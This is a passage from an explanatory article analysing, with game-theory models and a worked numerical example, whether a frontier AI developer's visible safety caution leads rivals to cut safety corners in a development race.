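# Cutting safety corners to overtake a visibly cautious AI rival

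## How a rival's visible caution could invite more risk-taking

Companies and states that compete to develop artificial intelligence (AI) each decide how much testing and other safety work to do before moving on to a more capable system. Safety work takes time, staff and computing power, so a developer that does a lot of it may reach each milestone later than it could have. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have modelled this situation as a race, usually with a large prize for the winner and some chance of disaster along the way. Most of them ask whether competition in general makes developers less careful. A narrower claim is that a developer that sees a rival being careful may decide that the rival is slow enough to overtake and that overtaking it is worth some extra risk.

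If one developer's visible caution leads rivals to take more risks, its restraint partly defeats itself, and rules that make restraint public could do harm. The question began to matter more in practice in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies spoke in favour of slowing frontier development. One obstacle, according to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is that each firm may think that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. That worry covers both a rival that would have pressed ahead anyway and one that does so because it saw the slowdown, but only the second is a case of caution inviting risk-taking.

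### The claim step by step

The claim assumes a safety–speed tradeoff, the rate at which extra care slows a developer or lowers its chance of winning. Cutting corners means choosing less safety than one could in order to go faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the tradeoff very simply. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the subtraction but adds luck, so a team with a lower score sometimes wins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, is more guarded, stating that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages". The assumption could fail, because some safety work prevents setbacks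 or makes a product easier to sell, and a developer loses little speed by doing it.

The argument also assumes that the rival sees a developer's caution before making its own choice. The first mover is the developer that chooses first, and the second mover chooses after seeing that choice. The leader is ahead in capability, and the laggard is behind. A laggard can be the first mover, for instance by announcing a delay before the leader has decided anything. The second mover may see its rival racing (developing at full speed), pacing (developing no faster than safety work allows) or stopping, and it may see this late. The detection lag is the time between a developer's change of pace and its rival's learning of it. A public promise to delay a release has almost no lag, but outsiders may not learn how fast a company's internal work is going until it releases something. Observed caution is slow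 or careful conduct that the rival can see in time to act on it.

A developer that sees its rival being careful infers that the rival is slow. This assumes that careful developers are slow, but a developer may also be careful because it is far enough ahead to take the time.

The rival must then judge that the lead is within reach. In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with capability 1.5 and safety 0.6 scores 0.9, and a laggard with capability 1.2 can pass it by setting its own safety below 0.3. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.2, it would score 1.3, and the laggard could not pass it even with no precautions. The leader's caution therefore creates an opening only for a laggard that is already close. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, finds that when the competitors are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does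 not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Finally, the developer takes the extra risk if the added chance of winning matters more to it than the added chance of disaster. For the rival's caution to have caused this, the trade-off must also look better against a careful rival than it would have against a less careful one.

### Best responses and who bears the harm

In game theory, a best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the other does. A pair of choices is an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. A game can have more than one equilibrium. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium.

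If a rival's visible caution invites more risk-taking, the two developers' levels of caution are strategic substitutes, meaning that more caution by one makes the other want less. They would be strategic complements if more caution by one made the other want more.

Economists studied a version of this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1984, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole classified the commitments a firm can make in front of its competitors. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy* summarizes two ways rivals may respond when a firm visibly commits to being "soft". They may turn tough, in which case the firm should not make the commitment (the "lean and hungry look"), or they may turn soft as well (the "fat-cat effect"). Which response occurs depends on the details of the competition.

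The effect of a rival's caution depends heavily on who suffers if things go wrong. Private harm falls only on the developer who cut corners. *To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race in which an unsafe developer may lose everything it has gained while the others carry on. A rival's caution then doesn't change how dangerous a developer's own shortcuts are, so it mainly gives that developer a chance to get ahead. Shared harm falls on every competitor, but each developer still counts only its own part of the loss. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this neglected harm to others from the effects of impatience and of the contest itself. In such models, a hazard is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens.

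The model of Roussel and colleagues shows how shared harm can work against the claim that a rival's visible caution invites more risk-taking. Each of two states either pauses or races. Pausing means maximum safety and still leaves some chance of winning, while a racing state that wins brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both. With a winner-takes-all prize, a capability gap of 0.2 and low technological uncertainty (0.1 on the paper's scale), the model's formulas give the laggard a 12 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. Racing improves the laggard's chance more when the leader pauses, raising it from 12 to 38 percent, than when the leader races, raising it from 3 to 12 percent.

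But if the laggard races while the leader pauses, the chance of catastrophe also rises from zero to almost 6 percent. If the leader is racing too, the laggard's decision to race raises the chance only from 14.6 to 15 percent, because the leader has already created nearly all the danger. The better chance of overtaking a pausing leader encourages the laggard to race, which would make caution a substitute, while the greater added danger encourages it to pause, which would make caution a complement. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the laggard minds a catastrophe.

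### Exploited caution and caution that invites

A developer's visible caution invites corner-cutting when a rival cuts corners because it saw that caution. If the rival would have cut corners anyway and benefits from the developer's restraint, it is exploiting the caution. The two cases look the same from outside, because in both a reckless developer is gaining on a careful one.

In the region of their model that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a small window to overtake. With the numbers above, the laggard exploits the leader's caution, but the caution doesn't cause it to race. It stops racing against a pausing leader once the harm it would suffer from a catastrophe exceeds about 3.6 times the value of a safe win, but against a racing leader it stops only once that harm exceeds about 16.4 times the value. Any laggard that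 races against a cautious leader would therefore also race against a fast one. The laggard also doesn't observe the pause, but only expects it, because the two states choose at the same moment.

As long as a catastrophe is less than about 2.5 times as bad as a safe win is good, the laggard gains more from racing when the leader pauses than when the leader races. If the laggard can only race or pause, this doesn't change its choice, because it races either way. If it could choose how much risk to take, the larger gain might well lead it to take more.

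Caution can be worthwhile even when a rival exploits it. If the leader pauses while the laggard races, the chance of catastrophe is under 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both states race. But pausing also lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) describes a similar loss. Suppose a method for controlling an advanced AI needs six more months of work after the system is otherwise finished. In a tight race, a team that does this work may lose the lead to a less careful one, and a large enough pool of competitors will probably include someone willing to go ahead without safeguards. Hiding the pause would do little to stop a developer whose willingness doesn't depend on seeing it, though it could in principle help against a rival who would be tempted by the leader's visible caution.

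In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm's response to a rival's caution depends on the risk of disaster. When that risk is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm in their model keeps going whatever its rival does, so it exploits the rival's caution. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival also stops, so a rival's caution encourages more caution instead of more risk-taking.

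### Seeing care and seeing capability

A rival's caution is distinct from its capability, and the literature on information in races is mostly about capability. Armstrong and colleagues report that a race can become more dangerous when teams have more information, by which they mean knowledge of each other's capabilities. No team in their model sees another's safety level before choosing its own. The same is true of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Neither result directly shows that visible caution is dangerous.

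A team's caution can be a sign of its capability. Suppose there are two teams, each of which knows only its own capability and regards the other's success as no better than a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' solution, each team sets its safety at half its capability, up to a maximum of 1. A team with capability 0.4 chooses safety 0.2, leaving a score of 0.2, while a team with capability 1.2 chooses safety 0.6, leaving a score of 0.6. The more careful team is also faster, because a capable team expects to win and gives up part of its advantage for safety. An outsider who saw only the safety levels should therefore conclude that the more careful team is more capable, and would be wrong to infer that it is slower.

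Reading caution as a sign of strength has limits. A developer that knew its rivals would judge its strength this way could feign caution. If a developer is careful out of conviction, or because its government requires it, its caution is little evidence of its capability and slows it down. A rival would then be right to infer that the developer is slow. The inference is also sound if the rival already knows the developer's capability from another source, because it can then estimate the developer's pace by subtracting the effect of its caution.

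In practice, information about a developer's caution tends to arrive with information about its capabilities. Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it does not spill over too much into other forms of openness. That condition matters here because a published test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks is evidence of care but also measures what the model can do. A rival that speeds up after reading it may be reacting to either.

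### Two comparisons

One test of the claim compares how the second mover acts when it sees a careful rival and when it sees a fast one. Any difference shows whether the rival's caution is a substitute for the second mover's own caution or a complement to it. Another test holds the rival's caution fixed and varies whether the second mover can see it. Only the latter test shows whether transparency backfires.

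Disclosing a leader's caution may not change how often laggards cut corners, even if they do so more behind careful leaders than fast ones. Suppose laggards cut corners 60 percent of the time after seeing a careful leader and 40 percent after seeing a fast one. Caution then looks like a substitute, since more caution from the leader goes with less from the laggard. But a laggard that sees nothing has to guess. If it correctly guesses that the leader is careful, it cuts corners 60 percent of the time anyway, and disclosure changes nothing. If it wrongly guesses that the leader is fast, disclosure raises the rate by 20 percentage points. The effect of showing caution therefore depends on what the laggard believed beforehand, which the comparison between careful and fast leaders doesn't measure.

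A leader that knows its rivals can see its pace can also set that pace to influence them, going faster to discourage a laggard or slower to encourage one to do the same. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, distinguished moving first from being seen to move first, and found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage. The reasoning, at least when players do not randomise, is roughly that the second mover in equilibrium already expects a particular choice, so it attributes a report of anything else to error and sticks to its plan. The first mover therefore has no reason to change its choice to influence the second.

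Better visibility can make firms either more or less cautious. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm that can immediately see its rival has stopped will stop too, which helps both to stop. But when the firms only partly trust each other, learning somewhat sooner that a rival has stopped can make early stopping harder to sustain, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to go first.

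### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof shows what follows from its assumptions, which sometimes settle the question in advance. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's falling back never increases a firm's proportional gain from pushing on, which rules out one of the main ways a rival's caution could lead a firm to take more risk. Simulations can follow many developers who copy successful strategies and show which habits spread under given payoffs, but the modeller still chooses those payoffs. *To regulate or not* uses modelling because there is not yet enough data on an AI race. Experiments test how real people act as second movers, and the results can contradict a proof's predictions. Experienced players in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, for example, did not behave as Bagwell's result predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an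 Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded both to their opponent's previous choices and to their own position in the race. This is direct evidence about conduct, but it comes from people playing a stylised game with no AI company at stake. Case reports describe decisions with real stakes but lack a comparison case. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount how the United States, believing Soviet boasts and its own air force's estimates, rushed to build long-range missiles in the late 1950s, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. The episode shows a state taking risks because it thought its rival was fast, but nobody can observe what it would have done if the Soviet programme had looked as slow as it was.

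## A two-move race worked through with numbers

The race below is invented, so we can replay it and change only what each developer can see, which we can't do with the missile gap. The numbers are chosen to make the mechanism easy to follow and don't describe any real company.

A leader and a laggard compete for a prize worth 1. Each chooses once whether to be careful or cut corners. The laggard wins with probability 1/(1 + e^*x*), where *e* is about 2.718 and *x* is the leader's advantage. When both make the same choice, *x* is 3. If only one developer cuts corners, *x* shifts by 1.5 in that developer's favour, so it falls to 1.5 if the laggard cuts them and rises to 4.5 if the leader does. This shift is the safety–speed tradeoff. The formula leaves room for luck, and Roussel and colleagues use a similar one.

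Cutting corners lowers a developer's payoff by 0.08 whether it wins or loses. This reduction might stand for repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. The rival bears none of it, so the harm is private.

| Leader | Laggard | *x* | Laggard's chance of winning | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 3 | 4.7% | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| careful | cuts corners | 1.5 | 18.2% | 0.818 | 0.102 |
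| cuts corners | careful | 4.5 | 1.1% | 0.909 | 0.011 |
| cuts corners | cuts corners | 3 | 4.7% | 0.873 | −0.033 |

Cutting corners raises the laggard's chance of winning from 0.047 to 0.182 against a careful leader, a gain of 0.135, but only from 0.011 to 0.047 against a fast leader, a gain of 0.036. The downside of cutting corners, 0.08, is smaller than the first gain but larger than the second. The laggard therefore cuts corners only when the leader is careful, so in this race the leader's caution causes the corner-cutting.

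The difference arises because, in the formula for the chance of winning, extra speed matters most when the race is close and very little when one side is far ahead. A careful leader makes the race closer, so cutting corners raises the laggard's chance of winning by more.

The leader, by contrast, gains more from cutting corners when the laggard does too. One developer's gain in winning chance is the other's loss, so cutting corners raises the leader's chance of winning by 0.036 against a careful laggard and by 0.135 against a fast one. The leader therefore cuts corners only if the laggard does. Caution by the laggard encourages caution by the leader (a strategic complement), but caution by the leader encourages the laggard to cut corners (a strategic substitute).

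As a result, no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. If both are careful, the laggard wants to cut corners. If the laggard cuts corners, the leader wants to cut them too. The laggard would then rather go back to being careful and avoid losing 0.08, and once it does, the leader would rather be careful too.

### Who moves first, and who sees it

If neither developer can see the other's choice, the only equilibrium has both of them randomising, which in practice can simply mean that each is unsure what the other will do. The laggard is indifferent between its options when the leader's probability of being careful, *q*, satisfies 0.135*q* + 0.036(1 − *q*) = 0.08, which gives *q* of about 0.44. The leader is indifferent when the laggard's probability of cutting corners satisfies the same equation. In equilibrium, the leader is therefore careful about 44 percent of the time, and the laggard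 cuts corners equally often.

Whether the winner cut corners matters most to the rest of the world, because everyone else gets the winner's system. When choices are hidden, both developers cut corners in about 25 percent of races. The leader alone does so in 31 percent and nearly always wins those races. The laggard alone does so in 20 percent and wins fewer than a fifth of them. Altogether, the winner has cut corners in 59 percent of races.

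| Arrangement | Leader | Laggard | Chance that the winner cut corners | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's choice | careful 44% of the time | cuts corners 44% of the time | 59% | 0.893 | 0.027 |
| Leader chooses first, laggard sees it | cuts corners | careful | 99% | 0.909 | 0.011 |
| Laggard chooses first, leader sees it | careful | careful | 0% | 0.953 | 0.047 |
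| Leader is committed to caution, laggard knows it | careful | cuts corners | 18% | 0.818 | 0.102 |

Now suppose the leader chooses first and the laggard sees its choice. The leader knows that caution would bring a challenge and leave it with 0.818, whereas cutting corners would deter the laggard and leave it with 0.909. So the leader cuts corners, the laggard never does, and the winner has cut corners in 99 percent of races. Someone watching would see a careless leader and a cautious laggard, with no sign that visible caution provokes a challenge. Because the leader gives up caution when it merely expects a challenge, a shortage of recorded cases in which a laggard cut corners to overtake a careful leader is weak evidence that the incentive is absent.

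If the laggard chooses first and the leader sees its choice, both stay careful. The laggard knows that the leader would match any shortcut, which would leave the laggard's position in the race unchanged and lower its payoff by 0.08. Visible caution encourages caution here because the laggard is the one showing it.

A leader may also be careful no matter what follows, out of conviction or because a law requires it. This caution leads the laggard to cut corners every time and lowers the leader's chance of winning. The laggard still usually loses, though, so the winner has cut corners in only 18 percent of races, compared with 59 percent when choices are hidden.

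Such a leader would make the race safer by hiding its caution. If the laggard takes it for an ordinary leader and goes on cutting corners 44 percent of the time, the winner has cut corners in 8 percent of races. Disclosure raises that figure to 18 percent. If the laggard had instead been sure that the leader was racing, disclosure would raise the figure from zero to 18 percent. Transparency increases the share of races won by cutting corners here, but by less than the leader's commitment to caution reduces it.

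### Favourites and underdogs

Economists have studied the same pattern in contests, where rivals spend effort they cannot recover to improve their chances of winning a prize. Effort corresponds to cutting corners in the example, so more effort means less caution. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that a favourite who commits in advance chooses more effort than it would if both players chose at the same time, while an underdog who commits in advance chooses less. Baik and Shogren (2008), in a comment with the same title that first appeared in 1992, define the favourite as the player whose chance of winning exceeds one half in the simultaneous equilibrium. They point out that the social cost of the contest rises when the favourite moves first and falls when the underdog does.

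In most contest models, effort can take any value, so responses change gradually instead of flipping at a threshold. Morgan and Várdy (2005) describe the usual pattern in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*. When a rival increases its effort, a player who is ahead does best to try harder and a player who is behind does best to scale back, so a player's best response peaks when the two are level.

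Fonseca's (2009) *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests* uses a contest in which one player's effort counts 7/3 times as much as the other's and the prize is 200. If they choose at the same time, theory predicts that each spends 42. If the stronger player moves first, it should spend about 86 and the weaker one should drop out. Applying Fonseca's formulas to the opposite order gives spending of about 21 by the weaker player and about 34 by the stronger. Compared with simultaneous choices, total spending barely changes when the stronger player goes first (from 84 to 86) and falls by a third when the weaker one does. The invented race behaves similarly. The developers' expected total loss from cutting corners is 0.08 both with hidden choices and with the leader moving first, but in the second case the developer that almost always wins bears all of it.

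If two unequal players could choose who moves first, they would agree on the weaker one. *Endogenous Timing in Three-Player Tullock Contests* (Baik, Lee and Lee, 2022) explains that the weak player avoids an intense fight by committing to low effort, and the strong player is happy to wait because it can then exert only as much effort as the challenge requires. *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994) summarises a proof by Wolfgang Leininger that this order also lowers total effort. In the invented race, too, each side does better when the laggard moves first than when the leader does or when choices are hidden.

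The agreement depends on the laggard being unable to change its mind, because its caution counts as a first move only if it can't quietly speed up again. Once the leader had also chosen caution, the laggard would want to cut corners, and a leader that expected this would not stay careful.

A third competitor can also undo the arrangement. Baik and colleagues find that when three players are moderately unequal, all choose to move as early as they can. Anyone who waited would face two rivals that wouldn't hold back, because they would still be competing with each other. Frontier AI has more than two developers, so the two-player result is a poor guide to whether a leader would willingly wait.

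Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, shows that favourites and underdogs respond as Dixit described across a wide family of contests, provided that both have the same technology for turning effort into performance. If their technologies differ, the favourite may no longer respond to more effort from the underdog by increasing its own. One of Kirkegaard's examples is a product developer that is better at unconventional thinking and so has more variable results. An AI laggard trying an unusual approach might fit that description better than one following the leader's path a few months behind.

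Seeing the other side's move may also cost something. Morgan and Várdy let the second mover pay to learn how much effort the first has made, which in an AI race is closer to seeing a rival's testing schedule than its released model. Even a tiny cost removes the whole advantage of moving first because, as in Bagwell's argument about noise, the second mover won't pay to confirm what it already expects. If the second mover can instead pay to see what the effort achieved, which is closer to seeing a released model, the advantage survives as long as the cost is low enough, because results depend partly on luck and are therefore worth checking.

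Their proof requires the first mover to have a single best level of effort. In the invented race, both sides randomise when choices are hidden, so the laggard would gain from seeing the leader's choice. That knowledge would be worth about 0.024 to it, nearly as much as its whole expected payoff of 0.027. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that a favourite can likewise keep the benefit of moving first by randomising, if the second mover can buy a more or less precise signal instead of choosing between a perfect view and none.

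Laboratory experiments support the direction of these results better than the amounts. Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, found that favourites who moved first spent more than the simultaneous equilibrium predicts, and that underdogs often chose their best response. Fonseca's subjects spent well above the predictions in total, but some bid very high and others almost dropped out. Both experiments involved spending money to win, with no risk of disaster.

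### How close the race must be

The invented race produces its result only if the private cost is between 0.036 and 0.135. At lower values the laggard cuts corners whatever the leader does, and at higher values neither developer cuts corners.

The size of the lead matters just as much. The table varies only the lead (the value of *x* when both developers make the same choice) and keeps the cost at 0.08 and the tradeoff at 1.5.

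| Lead | Laggard's chance if both choose alike | Gain from cutting against a careful leader | Gain from cutting against a fast leader | What the laggard does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.318 | 0.318 | cuts corners either way |
| 1.5 | 18.2% | 0.318 | 0.135 | cuts corners either way |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.135 | 0.036 | cuts corners only against a careful leader |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.009 | 0.002 | stays careful either way |

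When two rivals are level, one side's caution doesn't change what the other gains by cutting corners. This is consistent with contest theory. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) notes that the order of moves doesn't affect how much players spend in the standard two-player contest, and under Fonseca's formulas, equally able players gain nothing by moving first.

With these numbers, the leader's caution prompts the laggard to cut corners only when the lead is between about 2.1 and 3.6, which gives the laggard a 3 to 11 percent chance of winning if both developers make the same choice. A closer laggard cuts corners whatever the leader does, and a more distant one has too little to gain. The range changes with the cost of cutting corners. At a cost of 0.2, for instance, a laggard with an 18 percent chance would cut corners only if it saw the leader being cautious, because doing so would gain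 it 0.318 against a cautious leader but only 0.135 against one that also cut corners.

The effect also depends on shortcuts saving enough time. With a lead of 3, if cutting corners moves *x* by 1 instead of 1.5, the laggard's gain against a careful leader falls to 0.072. That is less than the cost of 0.08, so both developers stay careful in every arrangement. Above a shift of about 1.08, the laggard cuts corners only against a careful leader, as before. This holds however large the shift becomes, because the laggard's gain against a fast leader can never exceed 0.047, its entire chance of winning when both cut corners. Safety work that slows development only slightly therefore removes the temptation to cut corners, without anyone having to hide that work.

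### When both sides suffer the disaster

This version of the race replaces the private cost of 0.08 with a shared risk. If the winner cut corners, there is a 15 percent chance of a disaster, in which the prize is destroyed and each side loses *C*. A *C* of 5 means the disaster is five times as bad for a developer as a safe win is good.

A laggard that cuts corners against a careful leader wins 18.2 percent of the time. Its expected prize is 0.155 after allowing for disasters, and the chance of disaster is 2.7 percent. Staying careful is worth 0.047 and carries no such risk. The laggard therefore cuts corners only if 0.155 − 0.0274*C* exceeds 0.047, which requires *C* to be below about 3.9.

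Against a fast leader, even a careful laggard faces a 14.84 percent chance of disaster, and cutting corners raises it only to 15 percent. Its expected prize meanwhile rises from 0.011 to 0.040. The laggard cuts corners unless *C* is above about 17.8. For any *C* between 3.9 and 17.8 it cuts corners against a fast leader and is careful against a careful one, the reverse of what it did when the harm was private. (If the winner kept its prize after a disaster, the two limits would be about 4.9 and 22.1.)

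The leader stays careful at any *C*, even zero, because a 15 percent chance of losing the prize outweighs the little it could gain in speed, so the order of moves makes no difference. When *C* is below 3.9, the laggard cuts corners whatever it sees the leader do, and merely exploits the leader's caution.

The sign flips because the laggard's loss from a shortcut differs between the two versions. In both, a shortcut gains the laggard about 3.7 times as much against a careful leader as against a fast one. With private harm, the loss is 0.08 against either leader, so the larger gain makes a shortcut more attractive against a careful one. With shared harm, the loss is the added chance of disaster, which is nearly 17 times as high against a careful leader because, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a reckless leader has already created nearly all the danger.

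*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) finds the same logic in airline security. An airline can screen its own bags for bombs, but a bag transferred from a careless airline may destroy the plane anyway. Because a plane can be lost only once, screening is worth less to an airline when others don't screen. If one well-placed firm starts taking care, it can sometimes lead all the others to do the same. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which people who get vaccinated protect their neighbours and so give them less reason to get vaccinated. A leader's safety work could have that effect if it somehow shielded the laggard from the results of its own shortcuts.

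With *C* at 10, making caution visible can now help. The laggard cuts corners only if it is at least 93 percent sure that the leader is racing, and showing it that the leader is careful would stop it. A less certain laggard is already careful, because it would lose much more by mistaking a careful leader for a racing one than by making the opposite mistake.

Shared harm doesn't guarantee this result. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, study contests in which effort shrinks the prize for both players. When the smaller prize is the only downside of effort, both players respond to restraint with restraint if one player's effort reduces the further damage that the other's would do, and with more effort if it increases that damage.

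The invented race can also show the second possibility. Suppose the 15 percent risk arises only when both developers have cut corners, perhaps because either one's safeguards would contain an accident. A careful leader then makes the laggard's shortcuts harmless, so the laggard takes them however bad a disaster would be. Against a fast leader, it would take them only if *C* were below about 0.2. Whether caution reassures or tempts a rival thus depends partly on the technical question of whether one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe.

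Real shortcuts probably carry both kinds of cost. If one reckless winner can cause a disaster, as before, and cutting corners also has a private cost of 0.05, the leader's caution provokes the laggard into cutting corners whenever *C* is below about 2.1. Above that, the laggard never cuts them. With a private cost of 0.01, caution never provokes the laggard, and it restrains the laggard when *C* is between about 3.6 and 11.7. Caution is therefore most likely to backfire when the laggard worries about lawsuits and its reputation but thinks a catastrophe is unlikely to be much worse than losing.

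A weaker safety–speed tradeoff shrinks the reassuring effect too. With no private cost and a shift of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the limits of 3.9 and 17.8 become 1.5 and 2.5, and the laggard's choice depends on the leader's only within that narrower range. Below a shift of about 0.17, the laggard stays careful whatever the leader does, even when *C* is zero, because the extra speed doesn't make up for the risk of losing the prize.

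## Models in which each side chooses its safety level once

In most published models of AI races, each developer chooses its safety level once, before seeing what the others chose. These models can't show a laggard reacting to a cautious leader, but we can use each side's best response to work out whether a more careful rival would make a developer want more safety or less.

### Knowing a rival's capability

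Armstrong and colleagues published their model as a technical report in 2013 and as a journal article in 2016. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so the losers' safety levels don't affect it. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 minus the team's "enmity", so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Since safety can't exceed 1, a large μ means that capability affects the result more than risk-taking does.

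With two teams, the equilibrium depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both set safety at μ divided by twice the enmity.
- If each knows only its own capability, it sets safety at that capability divided by 1 plus the enmity.
- If both capabilities are public, the leader sets safety at its lead divided by the enmity.

Safety stops at 1 wherever these rules give a higher number. The formulas produce the following chances of disaster.

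| Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Public information raises the risk of disaster when two strong teams have similar capabilities. Suppose their capabilities are 3.5 and 3.4 and enmity is 1. If each team knows only its own capability, both feel secure enough to take every precaution. If they know both numbers, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.1, and the race ends in disaster 90 percent of the time. Public information lowers the risk when the teams' capabilities are far apart. A team with capability 1.2 that knows nothing about its rival chooses a safety level of 0.6, but it would take every precaution if it learned that the rival's capability was 0.1.

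As μ grows, public information does more harm than good. With private information, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. The chance of that falls as 1/μ². With public information, the winner is dangerous if the two teams are close in capability, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ.

Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that the team with the higher score, measured as capability minus safety, always wins. In the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* version of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness. A team whose score is 0.1 higher has an 88 percent chance of winning when *m* is 20, 65 percent when it is 6 and 55 percent when it is 2. As *m* grows without limit, their model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues'.

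In simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness (*m*) is above 6 and safer when it is below. Under public information, the danger comes from evenly matched teams. A fall in *m* affects these teams most, because luck then plays a larger part and a small sacrifice of safety no longer wins them the race. Weak teams that don't know their rival's strength respond less to a fall in *m*. Having no information is never more dangerous than having private information, whatever the value of *m*. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a new field and high once the remaining steps are clear, so they favour openness about capability early on and are wary of it near the finish.

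Their historical cases are also about capability, and neither involves a state that saw its rival being careful. The United States gave its delayed satellite project priority after Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, whereas South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race.

### From capability to caution

The same formulas can show what a team would do if it could see its rival's safety level. In the earlier example under the rules of Armstrong and colleagues, a laggard with capability 1.2 can pass a leader with capability 1.5 and safety 0.6 by setting its own safety just under 0.3, which makes winning worth just under 0.3 to it. If enmity is 0.5, letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.3. A safety level of 0.6 is therefore the highest the leader can choose without making it worthwhile for the laggard to overtake. This limit equals the lead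 (0.3) divided by the enmity (0.5).

The laggard's temptation to overtake a careful leader is already part of this equilibrium, and it limits the leader's caution. The laggard chooses a safety level of 0.3 without having seen anything, which results in a tie. The model assumes that the leader wins ties, but the leader would lose if it took any more care.

If the leader commits to a higher safety level of 0.65 anyway and the laggard sees it, the laggard overtakes with a level just under 0.35, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 65 percent. If the leader takes every precaution, the laggard overtakes with a level just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls to 30 percent. The leader's extra caution makes the race more dangerous if its safety is between 0.6 and 0.9, and less dangerous above 0.9. The laggard never takes less care than the 0.3 it chose before, so any increase in danger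 comes from the less careful team winning.

A leader interested only in its own payoff wouldn't do this, since its payoff would fall from 0.6 to 0.35 at best. With a smaller lead of 0.1, it would choose differently. It could then keep the laggard from overtaking only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, so it would do better to take every precaution and let the laggard win with a safety level of almost 0.9, an outcome worth about 0.45 to the leader.

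With luck in the race, the laggard's response becomes smooth, and its direction is easier to read. In the basic model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a team pays for a shortcut only if it wins, because only the winner's safety matters. Its best safety level *s*, if below the maximum of 1, satisfies

*m*(1 − *P*)(*s* − *vr*) = 1,

where *P* is its chance of winning, *r* is the rival's safety level and *v* is the value it puts on a rival's safe success. The term *m*(1 − *P*) is the proportional increase in its chance of winning from giving up a little safety, and *s* − *vr* is how much better winning is than losing. If the rival becomes more careful, *P* rises and losing becomes less bad. Both changes weaken the case for a shortcut, so the team's best safety level goes up with its rival's. This is true of leaders and laggards alike, which makes caution a strategic complement on both sides.

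For example, let *m* be 6, enmity 0.9 and the lead 0.3. The laggard's best safety level is 0.31 if the leader chooses 0.5, and 0.59 if the leader takes every precaution. When the leader takes every precaution instead of choosing 0.5, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 35 to 66 percent, but the overall chance of disaster falls from 57 to 27 percent. In this model, a laggard that already knew both capabilities and expected a fast leader would therefore take more care if it learned that the leader was cautious.

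Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar pattern among states. They assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy that cuts corners than when racing another democracy.

In the invented race with private harm, the result for the laggard was the opposite, because it bore the same harm from a shortcut whether or not it won.

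### Two options and a shared catastrophe

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two equally capable countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can take over most mental work of economic or military importance. Each country either follows a baseline path or accelerates by spending less on reducing risk. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from one half to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*.

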